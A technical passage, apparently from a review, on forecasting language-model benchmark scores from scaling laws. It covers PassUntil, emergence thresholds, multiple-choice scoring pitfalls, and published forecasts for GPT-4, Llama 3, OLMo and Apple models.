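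Hu and colleagues kept the same questions but sampled many more answers to each. Their method, PassUntil, samples answers to a question until the model has produced a fixed number of correct ones, r, and then divides r by the number of attempts. If r is 1 and the first correct answer comes on the 20,000th attempt, the estimated success rate is 0.005%. To limit computation, they set r to 1 or 2 and stopped after about 100,000 attempts. With so few successes, the estimate for a single question is very rough. It also tends to be too high, because an early success raises the estimate by more than a late one lowers it.

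With rates this small, a forecaster has something to fit. Hu and colleagues assumed that the loss on each token of the answer falls towards zero as a power law, with the same exponent for every token. The success rate then depends on the number of parameters, N, as follows:

success rate = exp(−c × N^(−α))

Taking the logarithm, changing its sign and taking the logarithm again gives a straight line against log N. The length of the answer changes only the constant c, so a long answer can produce an apparent jump on an ordinary graph even though the curve is still predictable.

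They fitted this law to models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and used it to forecast the results of a 2.4-billion-parameter model. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, their best method forecast a success rate of 5.987%, and the model achieved 5.990%. The paper highlights this relative error of 0.05%, which was the smallest among eight forecasts, covering two fitting methods and four combinations of task and training data. The other seven were off by 1.7% to 21%.

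The forecasts also extrapolated only a short way beyond the fitted data. Training the 2.4-billion-parameter model took about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, 2.6 times as much as the largest model in the fit. Training a frontier model takes roughly 10²⁶ FLOP, more than 100,000 times as much as the 2.4-billion-parameter model.

Hu and colleagues also found tasks that did not follow the law. They used PassUntil to test models on eight BIG-bench tasks in which the model must pick up an unusual pattern from examples in the prompt. On five of them, success rates improved faster than the law predicts, by a margin that widened as models grew. On the other three, the smallest models gave too few correct answers in 100,000 attempts to complete the curve.

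Hu and colleagues proved that if the success rate of each step in a task follows the law, having many steps slows progress relative to the law rather than causing this acceleration. The easy steps drive the early gains, and the hardest step eventually limits overall progress. To explain the acceleration, they proposed that a model may contain several mechanisms for solving a task, and that a faster-improving one takes over as the model grows. A curve with two such mechanisms fitted the data better, but they fitted it to results they already had, and they acknowledged that they had not predicted any of the accelerating tasks.

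PassUntil works only when guessing almost never succeeds, which rules out multiple-choice tests.

### Thresholds that remain under other scores

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by pretraining loss instead of size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested them at regular intervals on 12 datasets in English and Chinese. On eight datasets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, all three models scored no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved gradually. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

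Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with continuous measures. The probability the models gave the correct option began to rise at about the same loss as accuracy did. The Brier score, where lower is better, improved earlier. That doesn't necessarily support Schaeffer's explanation, because a model can improve its Brier score without learning any answers. On a four-option test, a model that puts all its confidence in one random option averages 1.5, while one that gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Before the threshold, the models did no better than 0.75, so they may only have been learning not to be overconfident.

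Du and colleagues found a bend in the curve, where improvement starts, rather than a leap from failure to success. This could still help with forecasting, because a developer that knows a task's threshold can use a scaling law to work out how much compute it will take to reach it. But Du and colleagues found the threshold of 2.2 by training models past it, and they could not have located it from models whose loss was still above it. The number also applies only to their tokenizer and training text. Their largest run used about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, around a two-hundredth of the 10²⁶ yardstick, and they say new thresholds are not guaranteed at larger scales.

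Chance may also determine when an ability appears. Researchers usually train one model at each size, but in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers that differed only in their random seed, which sets a model's initial parameters and the order of its training data. In one experiment, they trained 200 models at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into a group that could add the longer numbers and a group that mostly could not.

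As the models grew, the share that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. A researcher who trained one model per size could therefore see either a sudden jump or a smooth improvement, depending on the random seeds. The models still split into successes and failures when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer. There was also a real minimum size. Successful models appeared abruptly once the network had three layers or, in a separate experiment on width, two attention heads per layer, well below the size at which most models succeeded.

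The latest version of the paper, from February 2026, extends the experiment to existing language models. Training many large models from scratch would have cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues reset the last layers of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models to random values and trained them further, 80 times for each mix of data. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the data, the models with 0.5 billion parameters split into two groups. Models in one group scored near zero because they had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, while those in the other scored at least 25%, the chance level. All the models with 1.5 billion parameters scored about chance or better. The jump came mainly from learning the answer format and less from knowledge of the subjects.

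The loss on MMLU answers also formed separate groups, but the overall training loss varied smoothly around a single peak across the 80 runs. So a developer could forecast the training loss correctly for every run and still not know which models would learn to answer the questions. If 30% of runs at a given size would gain an ability, the best possible forecast for a single run is a 30% chance, and a company that trains one large model sees only one outcome. Zhao and colleagues worked with small or partly reset models, so whether frontier models split in the same way remains open.

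*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models (2025)* also reports changes that scoring alone would not explain. Several continuous measures of the models' output, including word length and vocabulary, jumped at the same time.

### Why a smooth curve found afterwards is not a forecast

Schaeffer and colleagues drew their smooth curves after they had results from the large models, but a forecaster has to choose the measure before those results exist. With hindsight, it is easier to find one of BIG-bench's about 40 scoring rules that would have shown steady progress. The forecaster must also know which task to watch, and the most surprising abilities may be ones that nobody thought to test.

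Wei and colleagues had already tried a smoother measure on six emergent BIG-bench tasks. Loss on the correct answers fell as the models grew, even at sizes where the usual scores stayed flat. This showed that the small models were improving, but it did not let Wei and colleagues predict the scale at which the scores would rise sharply.

Converting a smooth measure such as loss into a success rate requires measuring both on models that sometimes succeed. Hu and colleagues point out that a loss of 1.0 does not by itself imply an accuracy of 0.2. The p²⁰ formula avoids this step only by assuming that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is untrue. Suppose a model gets 95% of tokens right but its errors come in clumps of four. It then averages one clump for every four 20-token answers, and gets roughly 78% of whole answers right instead of the 36% the formula predicts.

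Even when the formula holds, small errors in the forecast loss cause errors in the predicted success rate that grow with the length of the answer. If the forecast loss is off by 0.01 nats per token, the predicted success rate is off by a factor of about 1.2 for a 20-token answer and about 7.4 for a 200-token answer. An error that would hardly matter in a forecast of pretraining loss can therefore make a forecast of whether a model can write a long program unreliable.

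A smooth measure can still help if the forecaster chooses it beforehand and tests it on later results. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* measures how well models predict each token of solutions written by experts. A model that cannot solve a problem may still predict the important steps of a written solution. Forecasts based on these measures had roughly half the error of forecasts based on generic loss or compute when extrapolating to 18 times as much compute.

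### Attempts to predict when an ability will appear

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell and colleagues brought out an ability in weaker models by finetuning them, which means training them further on examples of a particular task. On GSM8K, finetuned models began to succeed at a lower level of general capability than models that only saw examples in the prompt. The more finetuning data they received, the lower that level was.

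Snell and colleagues fitted a formula, which they call an emergence law, to this relationship. They then extrapolated it to the case with no finetuning to estimate how capable a model must be to do the task from a prompt alone. The method might work because small models have the capacity for some tasks but get too few examples of them in pretraining. It is meant to predict one generation ahead, from a developer's current model to the next. It also needs suitable training examples, which are easy to find for school mathematics and much harder to find for an ability nobody has thought of. To use the method on a dangerous ability, the developer would have to train a model to be better at it.

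Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to predict when induction would appear within a single training run. Induction is the ability to continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If "B" followed "A" before, the model should predict "B" after the next "A". Transformers generally first need a previous-token head, a component that lets each position use information about the token before it. Howe measured how strongly this component had formed and raised an alarm when the measure passed a fixed level.

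Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, changing only the random seed. The alarm came a median of 975 steps before induction appeared, a lead of about 15% of training. The order of the alarms closely matched the order in which the models gained the ability, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 would mean identical orders. The best rule based on training loss had the same correlation but gave a median warning of only 50 steps.

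Howe turned the alarm into a forecast with error bars by using 15 of the models to set a range about 300 steps wide. The range contained the right moment for all of the other 15. Howe then applied the rule to new runs without changing it. The forecast was right in all 10 runs with a wider model and less repetition in the text, and in 9 of 10 runs with a different artificial language.

Howe also tested for false alarms by training models that could not learn induction, because either the text contained no repetition or the network had only one layer. The rule raised no false alarms in the original language. Howe then designed a language in which the previous-token head was useful for another reason, and the rule raised a false alarm in all 10 runs where induction could not develop. These false alarms stopped when the rule required an early change in the model's behaviour as well as in the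 component.

Halving the learning rate made the gap between the alarm and the ability 2.27 times as long, so a forecast of 975 steps would have failed. Howe noticed that the alarm usually came about 84% of the way to emergence, and a rule based on that proportion was right in all five new runs.

These experiments ran on a single consumer graphics card and covered one ability with a known precursor. Howe found the same order of events in larger public models from three families, but there are too few comparable runs of those models to test forecasts for individual seeds. For most abilities that worry safety teams, nobody knows what component to look for. A frontier developer also usually has only one run, and has no matching models that are unable to learn the ability, which it would need to check for false alarms. Even if the 84% rule held at that scale, the alarm for an ability that appeared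 on the last day of a 90-day training run would come only two weeks earlier.

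## How multiple-choice scoring hides a smooth trend

Exact-match scoring can make steady progress look like a jump. Multiple-choice scores are also hard to forecast, even though the model only has to rank the right option first. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024; published at ICML 2025) traced much of the difficulty to the wrong options. As training compute grows, a model usually gives the right answer more probability, but it often gives the wrong answers more probability too. Its score depends on whether the right answer has a higher probability than every wrong one.

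### A correlation for every question

Schaeffer and colleagues used five model families and twelve benchmarks. Two of the families, Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, had been released in many sizes. The other three, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360, each provided one 7-billion-parameter model at 6 to 13 checkpoints, which are copies of a model from different points in its training. Pythia's 12-billion-parameter model also provided a series of checkpoints. The benchmarks included MMLU and tests of school science, common sense, reading comprehension and mathematics.

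Most researchers who study scaling average the scores on a benchmark before looking for a trend, but Schaeffer and colleagues analyzed each question separately. For each series of models, they calculated the correlation between training compute and the score on each question. A rank correlation of 1 means that every increase in compute brought a better score. They counted how many questions had a correlation above a given level, such as 0.75, and repeated this for several ways of scoring the same answers.

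### From log-likelihood to accuracy

Researchers often test base models, which have had no post-training, without asking them to name an option. They measure how much probability the model gives to each option as a continuation of the question, and count the most probable one as its answer. The calculation starts with the log-likelihood of the correct option, which is the total loss on its tokens with the sign reversed:

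ℓ = log p(correct option, given the question)

Taking the exponential turns this into a probability:

p_vocab(correct) = exp(ℓ)

The label "vocab" refers to the model's vocabulary, the full set of tokens it can produce. This probability is a share of everything the model could have written next, so it can be small even if the model would answer correctly. The next step discards everything except the options on offer and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1:

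p_choices(correct) = p_vocab(correct) / (sum of p_vocab over all the options)

Accuracy on the question is 1 if the correct option has the largest share, and 0 otherwise. The Brier score uses the same shares but keeps more detail:

Brier score = sum over the options of (outcome − p_choices)²

The outcome is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, so a lower score is better.

Researchers often adjust for length as well, because a long option tends to have a lower total probability than a short one. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) divides each option's log-likelihood by its number of characters when calculating accuracy. Suppose the right answer has 10 characters and a log-likelihood of −5, while a wrong one has 4 characters and a log-likelihood of −3. The wrong answer has the higher total, but the right one scores higher per character, at −0.5 compared with −0.75. The same model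 can therefore pass or fail a question depending on whether the scoring adjusts for length.

### A better model that gets the question wrong

In the invented example below, a larger model gives the correct option more probability than a smaller one does, but still scores zero on the question. For simplicity, the question has two options.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood of the correct option | −3.0 | −2.5 |
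| Log-likelihood of the wrong option | −3.2 | −2.4 |
| p_vocab of the correct option | 5.0% | 8.2% |
| p_vocab of the wrong option | 4.1% | 9.1% |
| p_choices of the correct option | 55.0% | 47.5% |
| Brier score | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 |

The loss on the correct answer fell by 0.5 nats, and its probability rose by 65%. But the wrong answer's log-likelihood rose by 0.8, which turned a lead of 0.2 for the correct option into a deficit of 0.1. With two options, p_choices depends only on this gap:

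p_choices(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap))

A perfect forecast of the correct answer's log-likelihood would not be enough to predict the change. Forecasting the log-likelihoods of both answers helps, but the forecasts must be very precise. If each forecast has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the error in the gap between them has a standard deviation of 0.14. The forecaster would then predict the wrong choice for the larger model about 24% of the time, even though an error of 0.1 is only 4% of the log-likelihood.

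With four options, whether the model answers correctly also depends on how it divides probability among the wrong ones. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of a model that puts 0.4 on the correct option. If it spreads the remaining 0.6 evenly, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model is right. If it puts all 0.6 on one wrong option, it is wrong. A probability above 0.5 on the correct option guarantees a correct answer and one below 0.25 guarantees a wrong answer, but anything in between can produce either.

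### How much predictability each step costs

In every model family, about 90% of the questions in ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, had a correlation above 0.75 between compute and the log-likelihood of the correct answer. Exponentiating the log-likelihoods to get probabilities keeps the models in the same order, so it did not change the rank correlations. Restricting the probabilities to the offered options cut the share of questions above 0.75 to about 40%. Converting to the Brier score then made little difference, but converting to accuracy reduced the correlations again.

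The other benchmarks showed similar patterns. Schaeffer and colleagues summarised each set of correlations in four ways, including the mean and the median, and checked whether the scoring methods ranked in the expected order, from log-likelihood with the highest correlation to accuracy with the lowest. Across benchmarks, model families and summaries, the order held at least 82.4% of the time with Pearson correlation, which measures how close the points lie to a straight line. With Spearman and Kendall correlation, which both compare rankings, it held at least 85.6% and 90.4% of the time, respectively. These percentages don't measure how accurate a forecast would be.

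Part of the last drop, from shares to accuracy, occurs because the score is coarse and can only be 0 or 1. Suppose that in a series of seven models the six smallest get a question wrong and the largest gets it right. Accuracy improves once and never reverses, but its Spearman correlation with model size is only 0.61, because the six failures are tied. A low correlation for accuracy therefore does not always mean erratic behaviour. Coarseness cannot explain the larger drop, from 90% to 40%, because p_choices can take any value between 0 and 1.

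The Brier score does not restore the lost predictability because it is calculated after the step that removed most of it. It is a smooth function of the shares, so it can remove a sudden jump in a graph, as it did for some of LaMDA's results in the 2023 paper. But it can still get worse as the correct answer becomes more probable, as it did in the two-option example, where it went from 0.41 to 0.55. The shares alone don't determine p_vocab, because 5% against 4% gives the same shares as 50% against 40%.

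### Probability on the wrong answers

Test writers choose wrong options that sound plausible, so a model that learns more about a subject may also learn to associate those options with it. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect options tended to rise together as compute increased. But among questions where the correct option had the same probability, the probability of the incorrect options varied by many orders of magnitude.

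One proposal is to fit a separate curve to every wrong option of every question. A test with 1,000 questions and four options each would need 4,000 curves, including those for the correct options. Averaging over the wrong options would not be enough, because whether the model picks the correct option depends on the most probable wrong one. The proposal leaves open whether such curves would extrapolate accurately.

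Schaeffer and colleagues also argued that shifts of probability among the wrong options do not cancel out over a whole benchmark. Such a shift can make the model's answer wrong or have no effect, depending on how close each option's probability is to that of the correct answer. Cancellation is therefore not guaranteed, but benchmark averages may still be predictable. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that the logarithm of benchmark accuracy follows a simple power law in compute if the ratio of tokens to parameters stays fixed. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test forecasts. They measured how orderly the results were across all the models in each series, without setting aside the largest models' results and trying to predict them.

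Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested in *DataDecide* whether small-scale forecasts improve when they ignore the wrong options. They trained 1,050 models of 4 million to 1 billion parameters on 25 collections of text, then used the small models to predict which of two collections would produce the more accurate billion-parameter model. At most small sizes, the plain probability of the correct option predicted this at least as well as any other measure, with a clear advantage on five of the ten benchmarks. Measures that penalized probability on wrong options behaved much like accuracy.

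Once the small models had more than about a tenth of the target's compute, accuracy and the measures that take the wrong options into account tended to predict better than plain probability, which sometimes became a worse guide as the models grew. The wrong options seem to add mostly noise when models are small, but they contain information that a forecaster needs later. Plain probability could therefore show early that a model is learning a subject without showing when it will start to answer correctly. Magnusson and colleagues predicted only which collection would score higher, which is easier than predicting the score itself.

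### Giving more weight to the tokens that matter

Other researchers have kept the loss on ordinary text or written solutions, but changed how much each token counts. In a worked solution to a mathematics problem, many tokens are routine wording and a few depend on the reasoning. Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, replaced the plain average with a weighted one:

S = −(1/N) × sum of w_i × log p_i

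Here p_i is the probability the model gives to token i, w_i is the weight of that token, and N is the number of characters in the text. They converted S into accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = γ + (1 − γ) / (1 + exp(−α(S − β)))

The constant γ is the chance level, while α and β set the direction, steepness and position of the curve. To find the weights, they added a scoring layer to a language model with 1.8 billion parameters. They alternated between fitting α and β to the known benchmark scores of other models and adjusting the weights to reduce the remaining error. The text consisted of 550 examples, mostly from the benchmarks. They fitted the method to smaller models from families such as Llama, Qwen and Yi, and tested it on larger ones, including Llama-3-70B and Qwen2-72B.

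The table converts their mean squared errors into typical errors in percentage points. BBH is a set of difficult BIG-bench tasks, while CMMLU and C-Eval are Chinese exams.

| Benchmark | Weighted loss | Plain average loss | Loss on the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 3.8 | 15.5 | 18.2 |
| BBH | 4.8 | 24.1 | 28.8 |
| GSM8K | 7.9 | 27.3 | 31.4 |
| HellaSwag | 6.7 | 5.6 | 18.2 |
| C-Eval | 6.1 | 16.3 | 18.9 |
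| CMMLU | 5.8 | 16.4 | 19.2 |

The weights helped on every benchmark except HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The loss on the correct answer gave the worst predictions on all six, even though Schaeffer and colleagues had found that it followed compute more closely than any other score. Schaeffer and colleagues compared models within one family, which usually shared training data, while Ge and colleagues compared different families. Ge and colleagues suggest that this loss is sensitive to what each developer put in the training text. One model may give an answer a low probability because that wording appeared less often in its training text.

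Ge and colleagues started from the large models' measured losses, so these results are not forecasts made before training. A developer planning a run would have to predict the weighted loss as well. The researchers came closer to that situation with two series of their own models, trained on different mixes of data. They included early checkpoints from both series in the fit and predicted scores later in training with a typical error of about one percentage point.

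*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* avoids choosing weights in advance by giving a small neural network the probabilities of 256,000 separate tokens, along with the model's accuracy so far. Given the first fifth of a training run, the network predicted the rest with an average error of 1.99 percentage points across 66 tasks. The usual S-shaped curve had an error of 3.56 points, even though it was given the true future loss. A version of the network given only average probabilities did worse on eight of ten well-known benchmarks than a version given no loss information. The full network's error bars were fairly reliable, with ranges meant to contain 80% of results containing 77.6%. But the method needs accuracy scores from early in the same run, so it cannot help before training starts.

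Two related methods use worked solutions. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) weights each token's loss by a frontier model's confidence in that token. The measures in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* include the margin by which the model's top-ranked token beats the solution's token, which brings back the comparison between right and wrong answers at every step. When used to rank 18 reasoning models on benchmarks left out of the fit, a combination of such measures had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the true order, compared with 0.36 for loss on general web text and 0.33 for the confidence-weighted loss.

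The token-based forecasts had the lowest average error in the 18-fold extrapolation, but forecasts from either plain loss or compute were more accurate on five of the ten benchmarks. This makes it harder to choose a measure in advance.

### Free-form answers and agent tasks

The models that Schaeffer and colleagues studied had at most 13 billion parameters and no post-training for conversation or reasoning. Stronger models will often put most of their probability on the correct option, which leaves fewer questions where a small shift in probability could change the answer. Current reasoning models usually write out their reasoning before answering, so their scores no longer come directly from the likelihood of each option. The 2024 results show why one common way of testing base models gives erratic scores, but they are less useful for predicting how a finished product will perform.

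Free-form questions have no list of options, so the scoring step that most reduced predictability on ARC Challenge does not apply. If a model samples its answer in proportion to its probabilities, its chance of success is the total probability of all correct answers, however the rest is divided among wrong ones. If it always takes the most probable token, the correct token must be more probable than every alternative at each point where a mistake would matter. The distribution of probability among wrong tokens then affects the score again, as it does in multiple choice.

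Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested forecasts of free-form answers with the Pythia family. They used 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH, a set of competition problems, and measured pass-at-k, the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts succeeds. They fitted this law:

−log(pass-at-k) = E + A / C^α

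C is training compute, and the constants E, A and α depend on k. They then removed the larger models from the fit and tried to predict the success rate of the one trained with the most compute, about 2.2 × 10²² FLOP. On GSM8K, forecasts for one or a hundred attempts were reliable if the fit included a model with at least about a hundredth of that compute. The error then levelled off at around 10% of the negative logarithm of the success rate. If the true rate is 5%, an error of that size gives a forecast of 3.7% or 6.7%.

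Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues also tried predicting the success rate from the probability a model gave to the reference solutions. On GSM8K, the constants in this law barely changed even when the fit used only models with about a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute, although the final forecasts were about as accurate as those from the other methods. On MATH, the exponent was stable over only about a hundredfold range of compute. Nobody has fully explained why the probability of the reference solution predicts success so well when a problem can have a huge number of valid solutions. They also ask whether the relationship would hold if developers began to optimise for it.

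Other free-form tasks have given mixed results. When Magnusson and colleagues used the probability of the correct solution to compare training collections for two programming benchmarks, their predictions improved from little better than guessing to about 80% correct. The same change did not help on two mathematics benchmarks unless they also measured the large models by probability instead of accuracy.

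Agent tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions with tools, also have no fixed list of wrong answers. A reference solution records the situations that an expert encountered. An agent that makes a different choice early on may face situations that the reference does not include, so its loss on the expert's later steps may be a poor guide to what it will do. The agent may also recover from a failed command, so one wrong action does not always make it fail the task. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* includes no experiments on agent tasks, and the evidence for the other token-weighting methods here comes only from benchmarks with fixed answers.

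## Predicting a score before training: GPT-4, Llama 3, OLMo and Apple's runs

Four developers have published forecasts of larger models' test scores based on smaller models trained in much the same way. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's results on part of a programming test, and Meta forecast Llama 3's score on a science test. The Allen Institute for AI forecast eight scores for its OLMo 2 models, and researchers at Apple forecast twelve for a set of experimental models. Some forecasts came within a point of the actual score, and others missed by more than ten points.

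### GPT-4: the loss and part of one test

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company forecast GPT-4's final loss by fitting a power law with a floor to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began and used no partial results from the run. It measured the loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data. GPT-4's final loss landed on the fitted curve. OpenAI described the forecast as highly accurate, but it published a graph instead of a figure for the error and did not disclose the amount of compute.

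The second forecast concerned HumanEval, the set of short programming problems, and used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The formula was

−average of log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed. OpenAI forecast the average logarithm of the pass rate, which differs from the benchmark score because it gives hard problems a lot of weight. If a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, its average pass rate is 50%, but the average logarithm corresponds to a rate of 30%. OpenAI therefore did not forecast GPT-4's score of 67.0% on HumanEval as a whole.

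The formula also needs a pass rate above zero for every small model. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model in the fit solved at least once in a large number of attempts. It excluded the 15 hardest of the 164 problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group, the only one OpenAI plotted. It was almost as good for the other groups except the easiest, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. One possible reason is that, in the formula, the failure rate falls toward zero as compute grows. If a small failure rate persists, it would show up most clearly on easy problems.

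This selection limits what the result means for safety, because the forecast covered problems that much smaller models could occasionally solve. Safety teams mostly worry about tasks that no small model can do.

OpenAI also reported results on Hindsight Neglect, a task in which models must judge whether a bet was a good decision given the odds, in cases where a good bet lost or a bad one won. Accuracy had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the decline. Extrapolating from the smaller models would have led to the wrong prediction that GPT-4 would do worse than they did.

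GPT-4 scored about the same on average on multiple-choice exam questions before and after post-training, so in 2023 a forecast based on pretraining still captured much of what the finished model could do on exams. The same kind of forecast would miss far more of a model's ability today, since GPT-5.2 was much more capable than GPT-4 at nearly the same loss.

### Llama 3: from compute to likelihood to accuracy

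*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta split the problem into two steps. Meta first trained models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters at compute budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP. It found the best model size at each budget and related that model's compute to the log-likelihood of the correct answers on ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions. It then extended this relationship to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to predict the likelihood for the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained with that much compute.

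The second step converted likelihood into accuracy with an S-shaped curve. Small models alone would have covered only the lower part of the curve, so Meta added its older Llama 2 models. The largest of these has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which took about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The target model used 3,800 times as much compute as the largest run in the likelihood fit, but only about 45 times as much as this Llama 2 model. Adding the older models required assuming that the curve is the same for both generations, even though Llama 2 had a different data mix and tokenizer.

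Meta says the forecast "only slightly underestimates" the final model's performance. Meta presents the comparison for this one benchmark as a graph, so it is unclear how many points the forecast was off by.

Meta also used these scaling experiments to choose the model's size. For its compute budget, the fitted law gave an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, and Meta settled on 405 billion parameters. Adding the training questions from GSM8K and MATH to the last phase of pretraining raised the 8-billion-parameter model's scores on those benchmarks by 24.0% and 6.4%, but barely changed the 405-billion-parameter model's scores. A forecast based on small models trained this way could therefore have been badly off.

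### OLMo: a ladder of small models

*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports the most detailed public test of a two-step forecast. The goal was to predict the scores of two OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion. The forecast was based on a "ladder" of 16 smaller runs, which combined four model sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with four amounts of data. The 16 runs took 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOP in total, which is 3.2% of the compute used to train the 7-billion-parameter model and 1.3% of the compute used to train the larger one.

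The first step applied Chinchilla's formula to each test's "task loss", the loss on the correct answer divided by the answer's length in bytes. The second step converted this loss, L, into accuracy:

accuracy = a / (1 + exp(−k(L − L₀))) + b

The constants a and b set the height and position of the curve, k sets its steepness, and L₀ sets its midpoint. Sixteen finished models would have provided few points for fitting this curve, so Bhagia and colleagues also used checkpoints from each run, about 1,400 in all.

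| Test | Error for the 7-billion model (points) | Error for the 13-billion model (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| PIQA | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Social IQa | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC Easy | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| ARC Challenge | 10.4 | 11.1 |
| Average | 3.8 | 4.2 |

The ladder worked well on half the tests. It worked worst on ARC Challenge, the test Meta had used to demonstrate its method. The ladder's forecast for that test was 10 to 11 points too low.

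Bhagia and colleagues looked for a way to tell beforehand which forecasts to trust. They measured how much each test's loss varied over the last ten checkpoints of the largest of their small models. Across ten tests, this noise had a correlation of 0.82 with the error of the accuracy curve for the 7-billion-parameter model. But the correlation depends heavily on WinoGrande, a test they had left out of the main analysis because it was so noisy. Across the other nine tests, the correlation is only about 0.33, so noise is a weak guide for ordinary tests.

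Using less compute for the ladder made the forecasts less accurate. On MMLU, the relative error for the 7-billion-parameter model was 1.3% with the full ladder but about 12% when the ladder used 0.1% of the target model's compute. For a fixed amount of compute, making the small models larger helped more than training them longer. Bhagia and colleagues used the same ladder to predict the scores of a 32-billion-parameter model, which took nearly 600 times as much compute as the largest ladder run. Errors were higher overall but within 3 points on HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa.

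All these scores come from comparing the likelihoods of the answers. The ladder doesn't work when the model must instead choose a letter from a list of options, because models this small can only guess. The OLMo models also guessed at first, but then their scores rose rapidly on every test at the same time, after about 70,000 training steps for the 7-billion-parameter model and 20,000 for the larger one. This looks like the jump in Zhao and colleagues' Qwen experiments, which came mainly from learning the answer format. Bhagia and colleagues could predict the final MMLU score in this format to within 0.4 points, but only by using results from the target models' own training, up to about halfway through the 7-billion-parameter model's run and a quarter of the way through the larger one's.

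### Apple: from compute straight to accuracy

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple skipped the loss altogether. For *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, they trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens. With the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed at 20, they fitted

−log Q = A / C^α

Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. Each benchmark has its own A and α. The formula resembles OpenAI's for HumanEval, except that it averages over the questions before taking the logarithm. It produces an S-shaped curve with only two constants. If α is 0.3, every tenfold increase in compute halves −log Q, so a model family that starts at 10% would rise to 32%, 56%, 75% and 87%.

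They fitted the law to runs between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and used it to predict runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error over twelve benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points. On eleven of them it ranged from 0.5 to 3.0 points, but on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, it was 5.6. Random variation from the choice of questions is too small to explain that, because with about 1,300 test problems the standard error is about 1.4 points. On LBPP, a programming test on which the models did poorly, the error was only 1.5 points, but that was 13% of the score.

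Krajewski and colleagues also tried a more flexible formula that allows one bend in the curve. It had a slightly larger average error, 2.5 points, but was more accurate on six of the twelve benchmarks. It cut the error on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, from 2.6 points to 0.4, but raised the error on GSM8K from 5.6 to 8.1. A forecaster would have to choose between the formulas without knowing which one suits the benchmark.

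The law was fitted only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, and reliable forecasts required a minimum amount of compute that differed by benchmark. Models trained only on the web text in C4 followed similar curves on general questions but did no better than chance on code and mathematics. Krajewski and colleagues did not provide error bars for their forecasts.

### How an accuracy curve magnifies an error in loss

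The Apple researchers argue that two-step forecasts compound errors: the first step gets the loss slightly wrong, and the second magnifies the mistake. How much it does so depends on the slope of the accuracy curve. For an S-shaped curve that rises by H points in total, with a logistic slope of k per nat, the steepness is

points of accuracy per nat = H × k × s × (1 − s)

where s is the share of the rise the model has completed. Take a curve that rises 70 points with a slope of 20 per nat. Suppose the loss forecast is off by 0.028 nats, the error that a 4% mistake in Kaplan's exponent causes over a thousandfold extrapolation.

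| Share of the rise completed | Points of accuracy per nat | Error in the accuracy forecast (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 350 | 9.8 |
| 80% | 224 | 6.3 |
| 90% | 126 | 3.5 |
| 99% | 14 | 0.4 |

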